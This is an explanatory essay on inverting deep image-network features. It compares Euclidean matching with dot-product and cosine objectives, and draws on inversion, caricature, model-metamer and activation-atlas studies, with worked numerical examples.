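# Why dot product objectives succeed where Euclidean matching fails in inverting deep image features

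## The inversion problem and the losses it can use

Feature inversion is a method for studying what an image-recognition network keeps from a picture. A researcher records the numbers that one of the network's layers computes for a picture, then uses only those numbers to search for a new picture that makes the layer compute the same numbers, or nearly the same. Apart from whatever the search itself adds, anything the two pictures share must have survived in those numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) gave the method its usual form for deep networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. According to *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026), interest in inversion has revived lately, largely because it has become central to generative models and image editing.

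How we measure "nearly the same" seems to matter a great deal. The obvious choice is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but when the recorded numbers come from a deep layer, matching them this way tends to produce images that people cannot read. Measures that reward vectors for pointing in the same direction tend to produce readable images, which is odd because the two kinds of measure are closely related algebraically.

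### Activations, their length and their direction

Most networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning that each layer runs one set of pattern detectors, called channels, at every position of the layer below. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the result as a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell holds how strongly one detector fires at one position. The values of all the channels at a single position form a list of numbers that describes that patch of the image. In InceptionV1, the classifier that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) examines, such a list might have 512 entries. The last layers of older classifiers such as AlexNet have no grid of positions and produce one list for the whole image.

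An activation is a list of this kind, for a whole image or for one position in it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat it geometrically: give every neuron its own axis, and any combination of firing neurons becomes a vector in "activation space". A vector has a length and a direction. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

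Dividing the vector by its length gives its direction, which depends only on the proportions between the entries. Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and another for pointed ears. Activations of 2 and 1 give a vector with the same direction as activations of 20 and 10, but a tenth of the length.

### Searching for an image

Call the recorded activation v, the target activation, and call the activation of the image under construction h. Inversion looks for the image x that minimises

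loss(h, v) + λR(x)

where the loss measures the mismatch between the two activations, R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the balance between them. The search usually starts from random noise, so that v is the only information it has about the original picture. At each step the program runs the current image through the network, computes the loss, works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each pixel would alter it, and nudges the pixels accordingly. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. A few hundred steps were enough for the early work; *Hypersolid* (2026) takes 4,000 steps at each of five resolutions, starting from a canvas of 28 by 28 pixels.

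The penalty R(x) is needed because v does not determine a unique image. An image whose activation equals or nearly equals the target is a preimage of it, and deep layers have a great many preimages. This is partly because a 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, while the last layer of a typical ImageNet classifier has 1,000. Training makes the ambiguity worse, since classification doesn't require an object's exact position or lighting. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five different reconstructions of one photograph from a 1,000-number code, all practically equivalent to the network.

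Most of the preimages are probably not pictures of anything. Training constrains a network's behaviour on natural images but leaves it largely unspecified elsewhere, so a search over all of pixel space can satisfy the loss with fine-grained noise. If the preimages were all decent photographs, having more than one would be harmless, and their differences would show which changes the layer ignores. An image prior is anything that keeps the search near natural images. It can be a penalty (as in the formula above), a restricted parameterization of the image, or a generative model that produces only plausible pictures.

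### Three ways to compare two activations

Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences, entry by entry:

‖h − v‖² = (h₁ − v₁)² + … + (hₙ − vₙ)²

It is zero when h equals v and positive otherwise. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

h·v = h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ

It grows when h turns towards v, and when h already leans towards v it also grows as h gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

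cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The dot product and cosine similarity are both scores to maximise, so a program that minimises a loss uses their negatives. Both count as direction objectives, although the dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths.

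Expanding the square in the Euclidean distance ties the three together. Each term (hᵢ − vᵢ)² equals hᵢ² + vᵢ² − 2hᵢvᵢ, and summing over the entries gives

‖h − v‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖v‖² − 2h·v

The target does not change during the search, so ‖v‖² is a constant and does not affect which image minimises the loss. Minimising the remaining terms is equivalent to maximising h·v − ½‖h‖². Euclidean matching is therefore a dot product objective with a penalty on the length of h. The penalty grows with the square of the length while the dot product grows in proportion to it, so beyond a certain point making h longer increases the Euclidean loss.

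A target with two entries shows what this does. Let v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Candidate h | Length | Dot product with v | Cosine with v | Squared distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), an exact match | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8), the target doubled | 10 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| (4, 3), the entries swapped | 5 | 24 | 0.96 | 2 |
| (10, 0), long and off course | 10 | 30 | 0.6 | 65 |
| (0, 0), blank | 0 | 0 | undefined | 25 |

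The doubled activation has exactly the right proportions, but by squared distance it is no better than a blank. Swapping the entries turns the vector by about 16 degrees and gives a squared distance of only 2. If the two entries stood for fur and ears, Euclidean matching would rate a somewhat different animal at the right strength far above the right animal at twice the strength. Cosine similarity reverses that order. The dot product also puts the doubled vector first, but it can favor a long vector that points in the wrong direction. In the fourth row, (10, 0) is 53 degrees from the target and still outscores the exact match, 30 to 25, because it is longer.

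The pull that each measure exerts on h tells the same story. Under the dot product the pull is always v, however far h has already gone, and nothing tells the search to stop. Under squared distance it is proportional to v − h, which fades as h approaches the target and reverses if h overshoots. Under the cosine it lies at right angles to h, so it turns the vector and, to a first approximation, leaves the length alone. (In practice h moves only as the pixels allow, and the pixels may not allow much of what the loss asks for.)

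If every activation has length 1, because either the network or the researcher rescales it, the squared Euclidean distance reduces to 2 − 2cos(h, v), and all three measures rank images identically. Any difference between the measures must therefore come from activation length or from how the search handles it.

Each of these preferences suits some purpose. Someone who wants to know which images the network treats as equivalent to a given one should match length as well as direction, since later layers compute with the actual values, not their proportions. Mahendran and Vedaldi had this aim. They divided the squared distance by ‖v‖² to make the error comparable across layers, so an exact match scores 0 and an all-zero activation scores 1. Someone who wants to know what kind of pattern an activation represents may reasonably ignore how strongly the synthesised image shows it.

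Sometimes no image matches the target exactly. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) discusses the templates of older object detectors, which score an image by taking the dot product of a learned weight vector with a hand-designed description of the image's edges. The weight vector for "bicycle" contains negative entries, but the edge descriptions never do, so no image has the template as its description. Looking for the image whose description is nearest to the template is therefore slightly odd, while maximising the dot product makes sense because it is the score the detector computes.

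Current work uses both families. *Readout Representation* (2025) inverts vision models with squared distance and adds a cosine term for language models, while *Hypersolid* uses cosine distance alone as its matching term. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine, which puts more weight on angle.

### Activation maximisation

The direction objectives come from activation maximisation, not inversion. Activation maximisation synthesises an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it under that name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They started from random pixels, repeatedly adjusted them along the gradient of the unit's activation, and rescaled the input after every step to the average norm of the training examples. With networks trained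 on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images, most of the nine random starts they tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern.

Inversion is complete when the activations reach a target value, but activation maximisation has no such target. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that in a network without normalisation layers, a search can raise the activations simply by stretching the range of the pixels. Activation maximisation therefore always needs a bound, usually on the image.

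A single unit's activation is the dot product of h with a vector that has a 1 in that unit's place and 0 everywhere else. Any other vector can replace this one in the objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the activation of a real photograph, with its negative entries set to zero, and called the result a caricature, an image that exaggerates whatever the layer detected in the photograph. A caricature uses the same dot product objective as single-unit maximization and starts from the same target v as an inversion. Unlike an inversion, it does not penalize the length of h.

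Later work applies the technique to other kinds of target. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to intermediate channels of convolutional networks and of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. *SALVE* (2025) maximises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a small number of active components. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes as v a direction found by comparing images with and without some concept, and maximises h·v/‖h‖, which is the cosine up to a constant factor. It also reports that this objective on its own often gives high-frequency artefacts, much like those in adversarial examples (images altered by small, deliberately chosen perturbations that fool a network). Olah and colleagues found the same when maximising single neurons. They suspect that part of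 the cause is the layers that skip pixels as they shrink the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A direction objective therefore needs a prior to give readable images, about as much as Euclidean matching does.

### The common priors

Total variation is the oldest of the priors still in wide use. It sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and adds the sum to the loss, so that speckle becomes expensive and flat regions cheap. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the form

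R(x) = Σ (a² + b²)^(β/2)

where a and b are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours across and down. With β = 1 they got isolated spikes at the points where the network samples the image. With β = 2 the spikes vanished and the edges went soft, since squaring makes one sharp step cost more than the same change spread over several pixels. The blur is a general drawback of the method: an edge is a high-frequency pattern too, and the penalty cannot distinguish a real one from noise.

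Jitter instead shifts the image at random by a few pixels before each pass through the network. Noise that depends on an exact alignment with the network's sampling grid is then not reinforced consistently and averages out, leaving pixels that help wherever the image lands. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who took the idea from Google's "inceptionism" images, set the range of the shift to about a quarter of the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of the grid. Olah and colleagues went further, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5 per cent, rotating it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifting it again.

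Frequency-based parameterisations keep the same objective but change how the image is represented. Any image is a sum of coarse and fine waves, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and the strengths of those waves. Olah and colleagues adjusted the wave strengths instead of the pixels, scaled them so that coarse waves change more readily than fine ones, and removed the correlation between colour channels in a similar way. In principle, every image is still reachable and the same image is still optimal. But the loss has many local optima, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that changing the parameterisation changes the size of the region of starting points that leads to each one. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues replace the preference for coarse waves with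 a hard constraint. They fix the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs and optimise only the phases, which determine where the crests fall.

Researchers commonly combine these priors. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses a Fourier parameterisation, random shifts and rotations, and total variation. Generative models are a stronger prior than any of these and give the most photographic results, but Fel and colleagues and others have pointed out that they make it hard to tell which parts of an image came from the network under study and which from the generator.

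### The puzzle

Both kinds of objective reward the same quantity, h·v, and an image that brought the squared distance to zero would also have a cosine of 1. In the classic inversions, Mahendran and Vedaldi could match even deep activations fairly closely, but people found the images hard to read. Objectives that leave length free are less strict, yet they are the ones associated with readable images.

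One explanation is that direction carries the content, as the linear representation hypothesis (the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space) would suggest, so matching length adds nothing a viewer could recognise. Another is that the Euclidean loss is a poor objective to optimise, because penalising differences in length steers the search towards poor images whether or not length means anything. A third is that the loss matters relatively little, and the quality of the readable images is due to better priors and the particular networks used.

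## What Euclidean matching recovers at each depth

Whichever explanation is right, it has to fit the results of Euclidean matching itself, and these are better than the word "failure" suggests.

### AlexNet in 2014

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran their first experiments on a close copy of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, whose units each draw on the whole image. They treated every step of the computation as a layer to invert, including those that set negative values to zero or shrink the grid, which gave twenty layers from conv1 (the first set of filters) to fc8 (the 1,000 class scores). At each layer they inverted the activations of 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not seen in training. Every search began from random noise. They repeated the experiment at three strengths of the total variation prior, each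 ten times the last.

To report the error, they divided the distance between h and v by the average distance between the activations of two different photographs at the same layer. Without some such yardstick the raw distances mean little, because 0.1 is a long way in a layer where all photographs land close together, and 100,000 may be a short way in a layer where they are spread out. On this scale an exact match scores 0, and handing in some other photograph instead of a reconstruction would score about 100 per cent. These are the average errors, in per cent, at seven of the layers:

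| Layer | Weak prior | Medium prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| conv2 | 12.4 | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

The error falls steeply with depth under the strong prior, but under the weak prior it stays roughly level until the last layer and then halves. So most of the trend in the right-hand column comes from the prior. Smoothing removes the fine detail that the early layers presumably respond to, so a heavily smoothed image can't match their features closely. By fc8 the network has discarded most of that detail, so smoothing adds very little error.

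If anything, the low error at fc8 suggests that the layer has kept less of the photograph. A layer that discards more of an image has more preimages, so a search has more ways to match the target.

Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred a weak prior for the first six layers, a medium one for the next six and a strong one from conv5 onwards. They chose partly by eye, because they thought the method should give visually meaningful images. At the preferred settings, the error is 10.0 per cent at conv1, 14.4 at conv3 and 25.7 at conv5, and then falls to 8.5 at fc8. The deep reconstructions they show are therefore deliberately not the closest matches they could get.

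Euclidean matching recovers something close to a copy of the original image from the first few layers. The reconstructions stay photographically faithful through all the convolutional layers, though they get fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers are arrangements of parts that resemble those of the original but are not the same ones. For example, an image of a flamingo reconstructed from the deepest layers contains several flamingos and pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes. Some elements of the original are identifiable even at fc8. An abstract pattern that belongs to none of the ImageNet classes also left distinctive traces at every layer, so the deep layers do not simply replace the input with the nearest category.

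Many of these pictures are still partly readable, but the weakly regularised ones are much less so. When Mahendran and Vedaldi considerably lowered the weight on the prior, the inversions of deep layers were still very accurate but had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". At fc8, weakening the prior lowers the matching error from 8.5 to 5.3 per cent but makes the picture worse. They took this as confirmation that the network has strong "non-natural confounders", images unlike any photograph that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph.

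The error is a poor guide to how the reconstructed image looks, even without a deep network. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted two older, hand-designed descriptions of an image's edges, SIFT and a variant of HOG. Both gave errors of about 11 per cent, but the SIFT reconstructions were much more detailed. Plain HOG had an error of 28 per cent, higher than that of any AlexNet layer at its preferred setting. This surprised them because they had expected a large learned network to be considerably harder to invert.

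### The 2016 follow-up

Two years later Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the experiment with jitter, a different optimiser and two more networks. VGG-M is similar to AlexNet but has more filters and samples the image more finely. VGG-VD-16 is much deeper, with thirteen convolutional layers. They could keep the error for AlexNet between 10 and 20 per cent at every depth by putting enough weight on the match. As before, a strong prior spoiled the match at shallow layers and made little or no difference at deep ones.

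These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because in 2016 they divided the error by the size of the target instead. On this scale a blank activation scores 100 per cent, and another photograph could score well above or below that, depending on how similar its activation is to the target. The change affects the scores of HOGgle, an independent program for inverting HOG that both papers test on 100 validation photographs. Its error is 66.2 per cent in the first paper and 60.1 per cent in the second.

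Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether an error of 10 or 20 per cent matters much by feeding the reconstructions back into the network and counting how many received the same class label as the original. With a suitable prior, the share was above 0.8 in most cases, including for deep inversions that look distinctly odd to a person. To check whether the search was getting stuck in poor solutions, they also inverted each of 24 photographs from 24 different random starts. Except under the strongest prior, the errors for a given photograph had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. This doesn't prove that the search finds the best solution, but it suggests that the reconstructions differ because of information the network discards rather than by chance.

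VGG-VD-16 was not obviously harder to invert than AlexNet, although it is deeper. Reconstructions from its last block of convolutions resemble those from AlexNet's conv5, despite three times as many intermediate layers, and they keep finer details such as a fox's nose and eyes. Ambiguity grows gradually with depth. At one late convolutional layer, different reconstructions of a spoonbill have their legs in different positions, and by fc7 there are several copies of the bird. VGG-VD-16 also tends to enlarge things. A monkey's eye is about 20 per cent bigger in the reconstruction, and the patches of an abstract painting are about 70 per cent bigger. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the original and "a number of scrambled parts" are equivalent at the deepest layers.

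The big change seems to come with the fully connected layers more than with depth itself. This makes sense, because these layers have no grid of positions to hold the parts in place. They still keep some information about the layout, though. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports that a network trained to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's activations recovers colours and rough object positions even from the higher layers.

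The 2016 paper also includes a human study, which the earlier paper did not. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research looked at pairs of AlexNet inversions of the same photograph and picked the one "whose content is more easily understood". The inversions came from 25 photographs and four layers, with no prior, a weak one or a strong one. People always preferred at least some regularisation, and at very deep layers they clearly preferred strong regularisation. This supports the choice of prior that Mahendran and Vedaldi had made by eye. However, the study was small, and it only compared images, so participants could find one image easier to understand without being able to tell what either showed.

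### Two meanings of failure

An inversion can go wrong because the search never gets h close to v. The resulting image then provides little information about the layer, and the remedy is a better optimiser or a loss that is easier to optimise. But a search can also get h close to v and still produce an image that nobody can interpret. For Mahendran and Vedaldi's purposes, this is a success, and they state explicitly that the image did not have to look like the original.

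Their deep results are failures only in the second sense. This matters for the comparison with direction objectives because a close Euclidean match must also get the direction roughly right. Suppose an inversion has an error of 20 per cent, and take the less flattering reading of that figure, as squared distance over squared length. Then the distance between h and the target v is at most 0.45 times the length of v. The angle between them therefore has a sine of at most 0.45, so it is at most about 27 degrees and the cosine similarity is at least 0.89. At an error of 10 per cent, the angle is at most about 18 degrees and the cosine similarity is at least about 0.95.

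An odd-looking inversion would therefore earn a high cosine too. If direction objectives give more readable images, it can't be simply because they find the right direction where Euclidean matching misses it. (A cosine of 0.89 may be less impressive than it sounds in layers where no activation is negative, because there any two photographs are less than 90 degrees apart to begin with.)

The original photograph is a preimage of its own activation, so its Euclidean loss is exactly zero and no other image, readable or not, can have a lower matching term. But a search that starts from noise will probably reach one of the many unnatural preimages first.

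### Model metamers

The clearest evidence on the second kind of failure comes from research on perception, where metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. A model metamer is a picture or sound that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. It is therefore a preimage, and it is usually made by Euclidean matching starting from noise.

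In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) made metamers for image and speech networks and tested whether people could recognise them. People recognised metamers from early layers but not from deeper ones. Other networks stopped recognising the metamers at roughly the same depth.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They minimised the distance between the two sets of activations, divided by the length of the target's activation vector, over 24,000 steps per image. They used no image prior because they wanted to know what the network alone treats as equivalent.

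Feather and colleagues ran into the first kind of failure at the many layers that end by setting negative values to zero. A unit at zero passes back no gradient, and noise leaves many units at zero, so the search has little gradient to follow. The researchers found these layers difficult to match until they altered the gradient at the matched layer so that it passed through those units anyway. Someone who skipped this step might well conclude that Euclidean matching doesn't work, when the problem is the missing gradient.

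The 2023 study depends on good matches, so it tests them more strictly than the earlier inversion work did. Feather and colleagues measured each match with two kinds of correlation, which ignore overall length, and with the ratio of the target's squared length to the squared error, which does not. They expressed this ratio in decibels, so an error of a tenth of the target's length corresponds to 20 decibels. They then computed the same measures for a million random pairs of natural images, and discarded a metamer if any of its three values fell within the range for those pairs. The network also had to give the metamer and the original the same label out of 16 broad categories. Passing the comparison with random pairs only shows that a match is better than chance, but typical matches did much better than that, with correlations close to 1.

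In the experiment, people saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 icons (aeroplane, bear, bicycle and so on). Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The images were metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs, mixed with natural photographs for comparison. Feather and colleagues first tested five standard classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts between layers. They later added five models pretrained on larger datasets, from work on CLIP (which learns from images and their captions), semi-weakly supervised learning and vision transformers.

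For all ten models, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last ones, while the networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised photographs. Many of the late metamers look like noise. People's mistakes at these layers had no detectable pattern, which suggests that they were guessing rather than consistently seeing some other object. Imperfect optimisation seems unlikely to be the cause, because the quality of the match did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Different optimisation strategies changed the look of the images somewhat, but recognition remained poor.

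Feather and colleagues also tested four self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture. Metamers from their late layers were also unrecognisable, although some of the models did better at intermediate layers. Networks trained to rely less on texture and more on shape did no better than ordinary ones. People also could not recognise late-layer metamers from two speech networks when asked to pick the word they heard from 793 options.

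Feather and colleagues tested five vision models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of the standard models. Training on random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit. The improvement was far from complete, since people still recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs, and choosing among 16 options lets them score above chance even on severely distorted images.

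It is not clear why adversarial training helps. Across 25 adversarially trained models, the degree of resistance to perturbations did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were (a rank correlation of 0.31), so the explanation may not be simply that resistant networks have fewer strange preimages. A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet also suggests this. One blurs its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. They are equally robust to adversarial perturbations, yet people recognised the first network's metamers much more often, at least at intermediate layers.

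Feather and colleagues also tested the classic method by adding the smoothness prior from Mahendran and Vedaldi's first paper to their own procedure for a standard AlexNet, varying its strength by layer as in the original. People recognised the resulting images better than those made without the prior, but less well than the metamers of an adversarially trained AlexNet and far less well than natural photographs. The prior also tended to worsen the feature matches. At an early layer under the heaviest smoothing, only 2 of 400 images passed the matching test. A simple prior therefore makes deep inversions more readable, but not enough for people to name the object reliably, a question the 13-person study left open.

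Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, and across all the vision models, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were largely the ones that other networks recognised poorly. The content of these unreadable images therefore seems to be particular to the network that produced them. If the images just showed what any good classifier has to ignore, other classifiers should have recognised them more easily.

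Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. This hardly affects their conclusion, since a single unrecognisable metamer shows that the network and a person treat different images as equivalent. It matters more for this comparison because it leaves open whether readable preimages are rare or gradient descent from noise is just bad at finding them.

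### InceptionV1 and the visualisation libraries

There is thus direct evidence that in ResNets and vision transformers, Euclidean matching without a prior gives unreadable images from late layers even when the activations match well. This is narrower than the claim practitioners tend to have in mind, that L2 objectives fail in newer networks and dot products do not. The metamer studies have no dot product condition. Mahendran and Vedaldi's caricatures use a dot product, but they start from the photograph itself, so they are not a fair comparison with inversions that start from noise.

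Such a comparison would be most useful for InceptionV1, because so much work with direction objectives uses it. For this network, the claim seems to rest on practitioners' reports and habits, not on a published test. Some of the relevant work has circulated only informally. In *Research*, an open issue about caricatures in the repository of the feature visualisation library Lucid, Chris Olah (as colah) describes caricatures as a powerful technique that the group had not yet fully explored or published on. He asks readers to treat the issue's contents like unpublished work described in a seminar.

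Lucent is a PyTorch version of Lucid, and its introductory example visualises a channel of InceptionV1. A modified copy, liv0617's *Lucent*, adds an L2 objective and makes the dot product the default for visualising a direction at a single position. The stated reason for the new default is that it is closer to the original Lucid. The accompanying notes contain no comparison of the two objectives.

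A default setting is weak evidence because it shows only which objective people in this community use. They may well have chosen it after seeing bad L2 images, but they could also have inherited it from activation maximisation, where there is no target length to match. Settling the question for InceptionV1 would require running both objectives on the same targets, with the same prior and starting noise, and reporting how closely each matched the activation as well as how the images looked.

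## How dot product and cosine objectives produce images

Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 paper contains both caricatures and inversions, made from the same networks and some of the same photographs. Any difference in readability between the two may not be due to the loss alone, because several other things changed along with it.

### The 2016 caricatures

For a caricature, the target v is the photograph's activation with its negative entries set to zero. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise

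−h·v / ‖v‖²

together with the usual image prior. Dividing by ‖v‖² puts all photographs and layers on one scale. The photograph itself always scores −1, an image that doubles its activation scores −2, and the formula has no lowest value. Only the limits on pixel brightness, the smoothness penalty and the end of the run after 300 steps keep the exaggeration in check.

The search starts from the photograph, where the Euclidean loss is already zero, so minimizing it would change nothing. The gradient of the dot product with respect to h is v from the first step, so the search strengthens whatever the layer has already detected.

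The objective strengthens different features depending on the layer. For a photograph of a red fox in VGG-M, the first block of layers saturates the colours. The second convolutional layer brings out long, straight structures, the fourth brings out round ones, and the fifth brings out the fox's head. The fully connected layers produce mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background. Other photographs and the deeper VGG-VD-16 gave similar results.

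These images are readable, but a caricature of a fox begins as a photograph of a fox. The starting image is one of at least four differences between the two procedures:

| | Inversion | Caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared distance over ‖v‖² | Minus the dot product over ‖v‖² |
| Target | The whole activation | The activation with negative entries set to zero |
| Starting image | Random noise | The photograph |
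| Length of search | 300 steps, then 50 without jitter | 300 steps |

The extra 50 steps probably don't matter, since Mahendran and Vedaldi found that these steps slightly lowered the matching error without changing how the image looked. Setting negative entries to zero has no effect at layers that already do this. At other layers it leaves fewer values to match. If a channel has a value of −4, an inversion has to reproduce it, while a caricature ignores the channel. The prior seems to have had the same weight in both procedures at the fully connected layers, where the inversions used the default setting. At earlier layers the inversions put much more weight on the match.

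The starting image seems to me the most serious of these differences. The paper's activation maximisation experiments, which also use the dot product loss but start from noise, give some idea of its effect. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised class scores such as "tree frog" and "goose", they could easily identify parts of the object or even whole instances, but the images were fragmented and scrambled, much like Euclidean inversions from the fully connected layers. The comparison is imperfect because the target was a single class unit instead of a photograph's activation, but it suggests that the caricatures owe much of their coherence to the starting photograph.

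### Caricatures in Lucid

Chris Olah, posting as colah in the Lucid repository, describes a caricature as an image with "a similar but more extreme activation pattern" than the original. He thinks the technique is important for two reasons.

Caricatures do not depend on the choice of neurons. A picture of a single neuron is useful only if that neuron corresponds to something meaningful. If we rotated activation space, each new axis would be a mixture of the old neurons, and the single-neuron pictures would change completely. The dot product of h and v would stay the same, because rotating both vectors together preserves their lengths and the angle between them. Caricatures can therefore work even in a network whose concepts do not line up with its neurons.

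Caricatures also allow comparison between models. There is no reason to expect neuron 50 in one network to correspond to neuron 50 in another, but a researcher can make caricatures of the same photograph with both networks. Olah also recommends caricatures for debugging, because if they come out badly too, the problem is not an unlucky choice of neuron.

These are good reasons to visualise whole activations, but they do not favour the dot product over Euclidean distance. Rotation preserves distances as well, and a researcher can just as easily use Euclidean distance to invert the same photograph in two networks. The 2016 caricatures are not quite invariant to rotation, because which entries are negative depends on the axes. Olah's proposed follow-up experiments would vary the architecture, training data and preprocessing, but not the loss.

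Among Lucid users, "feature inversion" can mean maximising a dot product. *Lucid Modelzoo*, a notebook that introduces the library's 27 vision models, makes its caricature by calling the function "feature_inversion" with the cosine exponent set to zero, which leaves a plain dot product. Their reports that feature inversion works well may therefore not be about Euclidean matching.

### Activation grids and the activation atlas

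*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies the same idea to one position at a time, synthesising a small picture for each position's activation and arranging the pictures in a grid. Grids from successive layers progress from edges to more complex shapes and parts of objects. These are some of the best-known readable images, and they come from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The researchers chose this network partly because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why.

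The images in the grids show the direction of each activation but not its length, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls a crucial piece of information. The images don't reflect length because doubling v doubles the dot product for every candidate image, so the same image still scores highest. (If the loss includes a separate prior, a longer v also has the side effect of reducing the prior's relative weight.) To show the strength of each activation, the paper scales the area of its cell by the activation's length.

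A grid covers only one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extends the method to a million. The procedure is:

1. Run one million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and keep the activation at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Arrange the activations on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the activations in each cell.
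4. Synthesise a picture for each average.

In a middle layer, the resulting map has a region of animal heads that changes to fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. An earlier layer shows mostly textures and simple patterns, while the last layer before the class scores has pictures closer to the classes. The researchers found that 100,000 activations were often sufficient.

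The atlas's targets are averages, which is a reason to use a direction objective apart from readability. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. The average of (5, 0) and (0, 5) is (2.5, 2.5), whose length is about 3.5, although both originals have length 5. Euclidean matching would therefore favor an image that activates the layer more weakly than the original photographs did. A direction objective can produce an image that activates the same mixture at full strength. There may also be no image whose activation is exactly the average.

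The choice of target also affected how readable the pictures were. The researchers tried replacing the grid averages with the centres of clusters found by k-means and similar algorithms, and judged the pictures worse and harder to interpret. They also warn that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. Caricatures avoid this problem because the same photograph serves as a reference for both models.

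### Giving the angle more weight

The atlas does not use the plain dot product. Its objective is

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product times the cosine to the power n. Setting n to zero gives back the plain dot product, and a larger n makes it more costly to point the wrong way.

With v = (3, 4) as before, the candidate (6, 8) points in exactly the same direction as v, and their dot product is 50. The candidate (0, 20) has no activation in the first channel and a large one in the second. It is 37 degrees away from v, with a cosine of 0.8, but its dot product with v is higher, at 80.

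| n | Score of (6, 8) | Score of (0, 20) | Extra length needed to tie at a cosine of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 50 | 64 | 1.56 times |
| 2 | 50 | 51.2 | 1.95 times |
| 3 | 50 | 41.0 | 2.44 times |
| 4 | 50 | 32.8 | 3.05 times |

The plain dot product scores the lopsided candidate well above the other. With n = 3 the order reverses, and the lopsided candidate scores about 41 against the other's 50. But whatever the exponent, making an activation longer can still raise its score. At n = 3, a candidate of (0, 25) scores 51.2 and is back in front. The last column shows how much extra length makes up for misalignment. At a cosine of 0.8 and n = 4, an activation has to be about three times as long as a perfectly aligned one to match its score.

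With an odd exponent, the formula can give a high score to a vector that points in the opposite direction from the target. With n = 3, (−6, −8) also scores 50, because the dot product and the cubed cosine are both negative and their product is positive. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the atlas in Lucid, uses n = 4 and does not let the cosine factor fall below 0.1. When h points far from the target direction, the factor therefore stays constant, and the search maximizes a scaled-down dot product until the angle improves.

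The factor in the code is not quite a cosine, though. The code averages the products over the layer's 512 channels instead of adding them up, and it never divides by the length of the target. The result is the true cosine multiplied by the target's length and divided by 512. For any target shorter than about 51, this can't exceed 0.1, so the floor always applies and the objective is just a plain dot product times a constant. The notebook does not report the lengths of its targets, which makes it hard to know how much the extra weight on angle contributed to its images. It also whitens activation space, a step that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recommends without claiming to understand fully why it helps. (A comment in the code labels one alternative "euclidean", but that function computes a dot product as well.)

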